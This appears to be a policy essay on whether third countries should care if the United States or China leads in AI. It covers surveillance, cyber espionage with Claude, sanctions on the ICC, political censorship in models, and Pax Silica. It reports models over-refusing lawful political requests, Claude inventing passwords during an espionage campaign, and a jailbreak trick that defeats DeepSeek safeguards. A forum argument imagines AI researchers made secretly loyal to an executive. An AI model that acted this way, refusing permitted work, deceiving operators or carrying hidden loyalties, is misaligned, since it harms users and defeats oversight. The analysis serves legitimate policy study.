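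The United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms in May. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the U.S. Department of State accuses MizarVision only of publishing images, but accuses The Earth Eye of supplying images to Iran and Chang Guang of collecting images to meet Iranian requests. Kasapoglu notes that the United States had earlier accused Chang Guang of giving images to the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, for attacks on commercial ships and the US Navy.

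American officials and experts disagree about how dangerous these companies are, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up near Venezuela months in advance, yet the raid on Maduro caught Beijing off guard. There is good evidence that Chinese firms used AI to watch American bases, but much weaker evidence that their labels led to a particular strike or that Beijing ordered the work.

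China's preparations against Taiwan are closer to hostile use by a government. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a user in China had built software with Claude for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The user's simulation included 12 Taiwanese targets, among them missile batteries, air bases and a command bunker, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. Account details linked the user to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of Anthropic's report and opposed smears against China. The case is evidence of planning, but not evidence that the Chinese army has adopted the software.

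### Cyber operations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them and took private data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

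Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. China's foreign ministry said the company had no evidence and that China opposed hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, so its estimate of what Claude did is probably more reliable than its judgement of who the hackers worked for. It did not name the targets, so readers cannot tell which third countries were harmed most.

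There is much less public evidence of American cyber operations that use AI, probably in part because such evidence often comes from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which report on users whose accounts they ban. An American spy agency with a contract would not be among those users. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can't see how officials use it. The United States spied on allies and sabotaged adversaries before modern AI. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that it had monitored the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, and experts widely attribute the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, to the United States and Israel. It would be surprising if American agencies did not use AI for this work now.

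### Surveillance and influence

Spying on a community abroad used to require many analysts who knew its language. People in China used Claude to do much of that work on Catholic leaders, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Falun Gong practitioners and Christians in Taiwan, according to Okezone's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), an Indonesian account of Anthropic's September report. They collected birth dates, immigration histories and social media accounts, mapped places of worship, including their floor plans, and had Claude write daily summaries. One user said he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. The targets also match the priorities of the Communist Party's religious-affairs offices, which makes a link to the state more likely.

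In February 2025, OpenAI described a similar operation in which people linked to China used AI to build a tool that monitored social media in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese security services. A government doesn't need a large budget to do this. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that one consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for collecting mobile-phone data.

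Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems to other governments. In a 2019 count for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. The count is old and includes ordinary police use, such as cameras that read number plates. For residents of Uganda and Zambia, the main risk is from their own governments. Newspapers reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in both countries spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the buyer's police decide whom to watch, the surveillance is not hostile use by China, although China's sales may still make repression easier. American companies sell such systems too, so a change in who leads would not remove them from the market.

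Surveillance by the United States is harder to document. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions because it wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. The surveillance limit protects Americans and would have done little for people in other countries, even if the Pentagon had accepted it.

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence that it has changed many minds. Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state spread a fake recording in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft said it was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube quickly removed the recording, and Lai Ching-te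 won the election, although he was the candidate Beijing liked least.

The United States has run covert propaganda against the people of an ally. In 2020 and 2021 the American military used fake social media accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine, when Filipinos had few others available. A US defence official later acknowledged the campaign. The campaign predated modern chatbots, which could write such posts in Tagalog for almost nothing.

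### Coercion through control of services

A government can also pressure foreigners by telling its companies whom they may serve. The United States has done this to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States isn't one of the court's 125 member states, and it objects to the court's investigations of American forces in Afghanistan and arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

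President Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges, including its Japanese president, and four current or former members of the prosecutor's office, according to the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). American companies risk large fines and their staff risk prison if they help anyone under sanctions, and firms in other countries often comply too.

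Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards. Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device, Newsday reported. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* reports that others lost their Apple accounts, and that when a friend sent the judge Beti Hohler a Christmas present through Amazon, the company suspended the friend's accounts. Newsday also reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's court email address, but JusticeInfo quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denying that the company had stopped services to the court.

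On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged allies to join the campaign and said it would continue without them. Eight countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Canada, objected in a joint statement.

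The US Treasury issued licences that let some dealings continue for now, including some computing and cloud services. The broadest licence ends on 7 April 2027, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Washington said the delay gave member states time to negotiate a solution to US complaints. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls it an ultimatum, which seems fair, since the court would otherwise lose its American suppliers.

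The pressure on the International Criminal Court has had some effect. Diplomats have discussed stopping the court from prosecuting sitting heads of state, and the court has replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. A project to give victims medical care is more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out.

AI played no known part in this, so the sanctions are not hostile use of AI in the narrow sense. They matter because the same legal power covers AI companies, and because the US government used it to change how an institution backed by 125 states works. By contrast, the government made no public demand when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Together, the two cases are stronger evidence of a threat than either is alone.

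Washington's request to a satellite company is a weaker example of coercion. In April 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian firm, told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the US government had asked it to. It had already been delaying the pictures by 14 days to keep enemies from using them in attacks. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Planet Labs said the government had asked every satellite imaging company to do the same, but its competitor Vantor said nobody had contacted it. AI was involved indirectly, because programs that label aircraft or damaged buildings need pictures to work on.

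Some of the people who lost access had nothing to do with the fighting. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, noted that people also use the images to follow refugees, assess damage and help farmers. Planet Labs' pictures had shown the extent of the damage to the school in Minab. An expert quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review thought a two-week delay was enough to protect troops and suspected that the longer ban was meant to prevent embarrassment. The motive is a guess, but the point about the delay is a good one. By early July Planet Labs was supplying images of the region again, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

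Armies that depend on foreign AI could suffer from subtler interference. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) suggests that a supplier's government could have the supplier slow a model's answers or substitute a weaker version, and that the customer might not be able to prove it. This risk is plausible, but the practice has not been documented. Beijing has similar power over Chinese companies, because an intelligence law lets it compel them to cooperate with its security services. It has had fewer chances to use that power on customers abroad, because fewer foreign institutions rely on Chinese cloud services. But its limits on rare earth exports show that it is willing to exploit dependence.

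### Being a target because of a partner

A country can also suffer because it hosts one power's equipment. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third centre in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks caused fires, power cuts and water damage. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed. Gupta calls the attacks the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

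Neither the United States nor China carried out these attacks, so they aren't examples of the leader using its AI against another country. The Emirates and Bahrain suffered because they are near Iran and have close ties to the United States. The data centres may have added only a little to the danger, since Iran was already attacking American bases in the Gulf. But the data centres gave Iran a way to interrupt ordinary people's payments, and a country that also runs its hospitals' or tax office's systems there has more to lose.

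A host government should expect this risk to come with access to foreign AI. The risk depends more on whose equipment the country accepts and who its neighbours are than on who has the best model. A Chinese data centre in South-East Asia could become a target in a war over Taiwan, whether or not China led in AI. Keeping backups in another country would help, but can conflict with laws that require data to stay at home.

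### Does leading change the threat?

Most of the documented spying needed only a capable model, not the most advanced one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Its Fable and Mythos models appear in only one, in which someone was copying the model's abilities. The others involved its cheaper models. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran an exploit workshop. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If students can do this work with a mid-range American model, a government whose own models are a few months behind the best can do it too.

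The leader also doesn't fully control who uses its models. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) notes that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces. Military AI has also spread. China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain use AI in targeting too, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, and the operations in Iran seem to have been new only in their scale and pace.

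Whether a hostile power leads in AI can matter less to a country than how likely that power is to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile power has a 20% chance of deciding to use AI to attack a country, and that the attack would succeed 70% of the time if the power leads and 60% if it is second. If a successful attack does 300 points of damage, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.7 × 300 = 42 points when the power leads and 36 when it is second. Keeping it in second place therefore reduces the expected loss by 6 points. If it is already second, halving the chance that it decides to attack, through deterrence or diplomacy, reduces the loss by 18 points, three times as much.

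The result would change if a lead made a much bigger difference to success. If the second-placed power's attack worked only 10% of the time, keeping it in second place would save 36 points. Anthropic's cases can't rule this out, because attackers had few chances to use Fable and Mythos, which were unreleased or restricted for most of the period. A model that finds flaws nobody else can find would give its owner a real advantage until others caught up, and a lead that nobody could resist would matter even more. Leading might also make a government more willing to attack, which the example leaves out.

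An American lead also makes Chinese operatives easier to detect, as long as the most useful models are hosted and the operatives use them. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the software for suppressing Taiwan's air defences, and it says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. If Chinese models were better, those operatives would have no reason to use Claude, and the public would learn less about what they were doing. This is probably a modest advantage for the countries they target, because the operatives can already download a good open-weight model and run it where no company can monitor its use.

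### Who has reason to worry

Taiwan has the strongest reason to care who leads, since it appears in the evidence on military planning, surveillance and propaganda. A Chinese lead would do little to make fake recordings more dangerous, but it could speed up targeting in a war, which could decide whether Taiwan's air defences survive the first day.

The Philippines disputes parts of the South China Sea with China and has a defence treaty with the United States. It also hosts an American launcher for medium-range missiles, and MizarVision says it can track such missiles across the Asia-Pacific in real time. That claim may be marketing, but it illustrates how hosting American weapons can make an ally more visible to China. The Philippines has good reason to fear China more than the United States, but its alliance with Washington didn't protect Filipinos from the American propaganda campaign about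 vaccines.

The threat to Iran comes from the United States, whose forces used AI to help select targets there. Chinese satellite pictures did not prevent more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Iran would prefer China to lead in AI, but it would gain more from Chinese air defences or a peace agreement than from a better Chinese language model.

Denmark's position has changed the most. It is an American ally, but Trump wants Greenland, a Danish territory. No public evidence shows that the United States has used AI against Denmark. If it wanted to, it could put pressure on Denmark much more easily by restricting services than by attacking, because Danish companies and public offices rely heavily on American software. They would still rely on it if China led in AI, unless Denmark also replaced its suppliers.

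These four countries fit the part of the indifference claim about hostile use, which gives a country reason to care who leads. But who leads matters less than the claim implies. Taiwan would still face a threat from China if China came second, and Denmark could still lose American services if China had the best model.

A country with no quarrel with either power has less to fear, but it isn't completely safe. Washington wanted no territory from Uganda or Peru, but it disliked the rulings of a judge from each country at the court in The Hague. The Ugandan judge, Solomy Balungi Bossa, said that Washington initially singled out the two of them while sparing Canadian, British and Polish judges on the same bench. She believed it chose them because their countries had less influence.

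## Would a decisive American lead treat outsiders better than a Chinese one?

If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, no other country could make it share its AI or stop it from using AI against them. Other countries would depend on its goodwill for access and safety. Most of them would probably do somewhat better under the United States than under China. But many of the usual reasons for thinking so are about how each government treats its own citizens, not foreigners. Whether the leader keeps control of its AI at all could easily matter more than which country leads.

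### How a lead could become decisive

According to the dominance doctrine, a leader whose AI does AI research could keep widening its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that chips would reinforce this, because a lab with more of them can run more experiments and so finds more ways to improve its models. It suggests that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain from both policies.

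A lead in time is decisive only if the leader can turn it into power its rivals can't resist. Suppose AI lets the leader double its stock of factories and weapons every T months, and the rival follows the same path L months later. The leader then has 2^(L/T) times as much as the rival. With an eight-month lead, that is 1.6 times as much if the stock doubles every year, but 16 times if it doubles every two months. With a two-year lead, the figures are 4 and 4,096.

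The slower rate seems more likely at first, because mines, power stations and machine tools take a long time to build. China also starts with more industrial robots, so the United States could have better AI models and still produce fewer drones.

Followers can also catch up by copying published methods, training on the leader's outputs or stealing its models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the model lagged by eight months, but by only about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. If AI speeds up research, an eight-month lead could represent far more progress than it does now.

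Nuclear deterrence is another obstacle. To disarm a nuclear rival, a leader would have to find or intercept nearly every missile, including those on submarines, and it could lose a city through a single mistake. Most third countries have no nuclear weapons, and the United States could already defeat most of them. If it gained a decisive advantage, they would also be unable to turn to another great power for help.

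Anthropic itself doesn't expect a finish line after which one side has won for good, and predicts a continuing contest instead.

### A question from an outsider

In April 2025 a writer who was neither American nor Chinese posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government. The writer assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of a great power, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AGI. The writer didn't find it obvious that outsiders should support either.

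Some respondents doubted that an AI would take on its country's values. An American AI might serve the president, the constitution, the heads of Google or OpenAI, or whoever was in the room. One participant expected governments to take over any lab that got close to superintelligence, arguing that no government would have let a private company decide how to use the first atomic bomb. If that is right, the president's character matters more than the engineers' values.

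Another participant objected that people rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between China getting it six to 12 months after the United States and getting it three to six months after. Most policies that outsiders could support would change only the size of the American lead.

### Elections, courts and the press

Many arguments for an American lead start from the limits on American leaders. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and journalists can expose what officials want to hide. The Chinese Communist Party faces much weaker limits.

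These limits help foreigners only indirectly, mainly when enough Americans share their interests, for example in avoiding a war. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, and the US constitution gives them much less protection abroad than it gives Americans. The US sanctioned judges in The Hague despite having a free press and independent courts.

A participant in the LessWrong thread thought the best argument for an American lead was that someone much more ethical would replace Trump in under four years. That may be too late, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

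Turnover also exposes outsiders to many leaders. Suppose each four-year term brings a 10% chance of a president who uses a decisive advantage against other countries. Over seven terms, or 28 years, the chance of at least one such president is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. That president would have to leave office, unlike a dictator, who could stay for decades. But some of the harm could outlast the presidency, because a successor can lift sanctions much more easily than undo a war.

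Controlling a superintelligence could weaken these limits, because its owner would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. One participant thought a secret takeover was implausible, since it would require many researchers to break the law and trust one another to keep quiet. Another replied that the researchers could be AI systems ordered to make their successors secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. If AI can do that much research without human checks, American institutions would protect foreigners much less than they do today.

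### Accidents and safety research

Openness helps outsiders more directly, because an AI that escapes control could harm them too. One participant argued that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents in China, citing the Communist Party's suppression of information about Covid's origins. Another replied that leading labs publish little in any country. That is a fair point about research, but an American engineer who sees something dangerous can go to a newspaper with much less fear of prison than a Chinese engineer can.

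American openness isn't guaranteed either. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. It had lost two leaders since April and had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration could apparently block the results, but a political opponent could publicly demand an explanation, which would be much harder in China.

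American labs also publish more about safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As one participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out, there is some debate in China about AI causing human extinction, but it is much less prominent than in the United States.

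Tests of the models' safeguards are harder to interpret. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, while American models answered 8%. An earlier Cisco test found a much smaller gap. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block 100% of the harmful prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. The American models in the NIST test were newer, which probably explains part of the difference. Both tests measure how easily users can misuse a model, which is a poor guide to whether its developer could control an AI far more intelligent than people.

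Overall, the evidence on safety favours the United States. Because China is behind now, a Chinese lead would also probably start out narrow, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that close competitors take more risks.

### Moral progress and universal values

If an AI could preserve its owner's values for centuries, the owner's ability to correct moral mistakes might matter more than its initial values. Supporters of an American lead argue that open societies are better at this. One participant cited the White House, which slaves helped build and where a Black president later lived.

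But this argument applies to any country with free institutions, not only the United States. Another participant cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to compare support for values such as personal autonomy and gender equality. Japan scored above the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. Taiwan, which shares much of its culture with China, is a democracy.

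Americans also tend to think their values apply to everyone, which gives them a reason both to care about foreigners and to interfere with them. One participant imagined a Chinese AI that treated Confucianism as right for China and left other countries alone as long as they didn't harm Chinese interests. A European democracy might find American universalism reassuring, while a Gulf monarchy might prefer to be left alone.

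The slogan "America First" makes the American attitude less certain. An American participant said it was at least controversial among American intellectuals, while people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. A limited number of conversations is weak evidence, and the president who campaigned on the slogan has more influence over foreign policy than the intellectuals who dislike it.

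The participants also disagreed about which country would share AI's wealth more fairly. One expected China to, because the Communist Party restrains private companies, and another pointed out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". Both were mainly discussing how a government treats its own citizens. A government with a decisive advantage would no longer have to compete with its rival for foreign customers or friends, so it would face much less pressure to offer foreigners good terms.

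### Amodei's coalition

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that would let outsiders share in an American lead. An informal coalition of democracies would work closely with private companies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use AI to secure military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support.

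That would be a good offer for a democracy that already sides with Washington. A neutral country would have to give up its neutrality, and an unelected ruler might have to risk losing power. Members would also depend on the United States, which has most of the chips. The June 2026 export order made no exception for democracies or allies.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, The Decoder reported. He also worried that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button". Critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US government track migrants. Amodei's rule would protect foreigners if the government followed it, but foreigners couldn't enforce it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*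 noted that he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These aims can conflict if the lead is small.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from the Communist Party's use of AI for repression. A government can be brutal at home without threatening anyone abroad. Anthropic answers that China already sells surveillance technology to other autocrats, and that AI could remove a dictator's need for people to carry out repression. If a government no longer needed many people to control a population, occupying a foreign country would also become easier, for Washington as well as Beijing.

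### The two records abroad

The easiest argument against an American lead is based on foreign policy. The United States has fought or sponsored wars in many countries, and in 2026 alone it attacked Iran and seized Venezuela's president. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

In a discussion DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that China might be a better steward of AI than the United States. The participant also said that, apart from its claim to Taiwan, China showed no sign of the broad expansion Japan pursued in the 1930s. Someone who had spent almost a decade in China replied that it had lacked the power to expand. The two countries' records are hard to compare because the United States has had far more opportunity to use force abroad.

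China's conduct in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong shows how it acts where nobody can stop it. Beijing regards all three as its own territory, so its conduct there may be a poor guide to how it would treat Brazil, but it is a much better guide to how it would treat Taiwan, which Beijing also regards as its own.

The United States had something close to a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to take over the world. A participant in the LessWrong thread counted this in its favour. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, so the restraint wasn't entirely voluntary. The example supports a modest preference for the United States, though Trump's threats against allies' territory make it less reassuring than it would have been ten years ago.

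### Would the party stop a dangerous AI sooner?

Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system, discussed the Chinese Communist Party's approach to AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and some listeners drew an argument for a Chinese lead from his remarks. They argue that the party doesn't tolerate rivals, and that an AI its leaders couldn't control would be a rival. If the party puts officials in companies and agencies to watch for such a system, it might shut it down sooner than an American government reluctant to interfere with business. The party would be acting to keep power, but the shutdown would make everyone safer.

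China has some of the regulatory process needed for this. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that companies whose AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before a public launch. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. But the auditors concentrate on politically sensitive answers, and a model could repeat the party's views perfectly while deceiving the people who run it.

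Officials might also hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl accident. A worried Chinese engineer would have to warn the party privately and hope it listened.

Even if Shih's listeners are right, the party would have much less reason to stop an AI that threatened only foreigners. Tight control lowers the risk of a runaway AI, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the party itself is the danger.

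### Political slant in today's models

Chinese models censor subjects that the Chinese government censors. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10–60% of the time and the others at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

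The US government's results are similar. In 2025, NIST compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, who oversees NIST as commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so his department had an interest in the outcome.

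NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 gave no results on censorship.

Language matters to third countries because most of their people would not use a model in Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, found almost the same censorship in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Chatbots can have extra filters that a downloaded model lacks, which may explain why these results differ from NIST's.

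In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
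| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. An activist in Kenya would therefore probably get more help from these models with a campaign against the Kenyan government than with one against Beijing. In a separate comparison using harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that Chinese models were especially strict about politics.

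American models have a milder form of the same problem. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% about freer ones, although the board sent the requests from Australia. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi but wrote all five against Trump. Two other American models refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid the problem.

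Training data may be part of the cause. In a *Nature* study that Osmonbekov also describes, researchers put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. When they trained one of Meta's models on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news, it gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

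These tests are not much help in predicting how either government would use a decisive advantage. A government that wanted to coerce Denmark or the Philippines would give orders to its army and its companies, regardless of how its country's chatbots answered questions about protests. Developers can also change a model's slant quickly. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that one DeepSeek model gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the next, released about a month later, did so for only 30%. At most, the tests suggest that Beijing can get companies to build its political restrictions into products that people use abroad.

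### If nobody controls the AI

Several participants in the LessWrong thread thought the comparison was irrelevant because neither country could control a superintelligence. If it killed everyone, its developers' nationality wouldn't matter. But which country led could still affect how likely that was, since one might take more care than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider values a future under American control at 60 points, one under Chinese control at 40, and one in which humans lose control of AI at zero. If whichever country leads has a 10% chance of losing control, an American lead is worth 54 points and a Chinese lead 36. If the chance is 90%, they are worth 6 and 4, so the outsider has little reason to care who leads.

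If the United States could secure its lead only by rushing, and rushing raised its chance of losing control to 40%, an American lead would be worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 points, the same as a Chinese lead with a 10% risk (0.9 × 40). So even an outsider who thinks American control would be 50% better than Chinese control should oppose an American rush that raises the risk above 40%.

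## How have allies of the United States responded?

Since the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, allied governments have moved closer to Washington while also funding their own AI. The European Union joined an American-led pact on AI supply chains on 23 June, eleven days after the ban began and a week before it ended. On 30 June, Japan chose a group of companies to build a national model with up to a trillion yen of public money.

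### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a pact that aims to make the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, less dependent on China. The other six founding signatories were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and 25 had signed in total by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Germany and Greece joined along with the EU. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* reports that Taiwan endorsed the pact without signing it. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, wanted the pact to be more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

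Several members control chokepoints, steps in the supply chain that few suppliers can carry out. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the silicon wafers used in advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

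Members commit to little under the pact. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* points out that the founding declaration is two pages long, isn't binding and has no enforcement mechanism. Signatories want to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology and to build data centres and networks that "countries of concern" don't control. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access" to the whole range of AI technology for trusted partners, according to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. No government could have used that wording to regain access to Fable 5. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reported that when India signed in February 2026, Helberg said members were rejecting "weaponised dependency". He was presumably referring to China.

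Washington has since asked for more. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging'* (2026) reported that the State Department warned in October that a country can't be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain but no EU member, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The text, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and promises working groups, but includes no funding or penalties.

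So far the pact has produced mostly plans. In June American officials announced $50 million in aid and a training scheme with Stanford University, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). They also announced Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship AI goods through Panama (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, reported a proposed $250 million fund in December. Even if governments pay for the fund, it would be about a tenth of what Japan is giving its national model project in a single year.

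The biggest project is a 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines, a US treaty ally. Philippine officials expect it to create 130,000–190,000 direct jobs and hope to start development by 2027, according to the Daily Tribune's *Government defends Philippines’ role in Pax Silica* (2026). The two governments had still not signed the agreement in mid-November. *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026) reported at the time that a local policy group was asking who would own the land, the data and the chips, and feared that the Philippines would control only raw materials and labour.

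### Japan

Japan has followed US policy on China while spending money to depend less on the United States. In 2023, after American pressure, it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2025, it decided to support a domestic AI model. Officials worried that foreign models were trained mostly on English text and reflected their makers' opinions. In one case, DeepSeek's chatbot described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory when a senior politician asked about them, according to Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support*.

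On 30 June 2026, Japan's industry ministry chose the SoftBank-led group to build the model, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Khaleej Times' *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) reports that the group's company, Noetra, is due to have 44 corporate investors and will concentrate on AI for robots and factories. The company can receive up to one trillion yen (about $6.1 billion) over five years. The first 387.3 billion yen comes in fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress, according to Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026).

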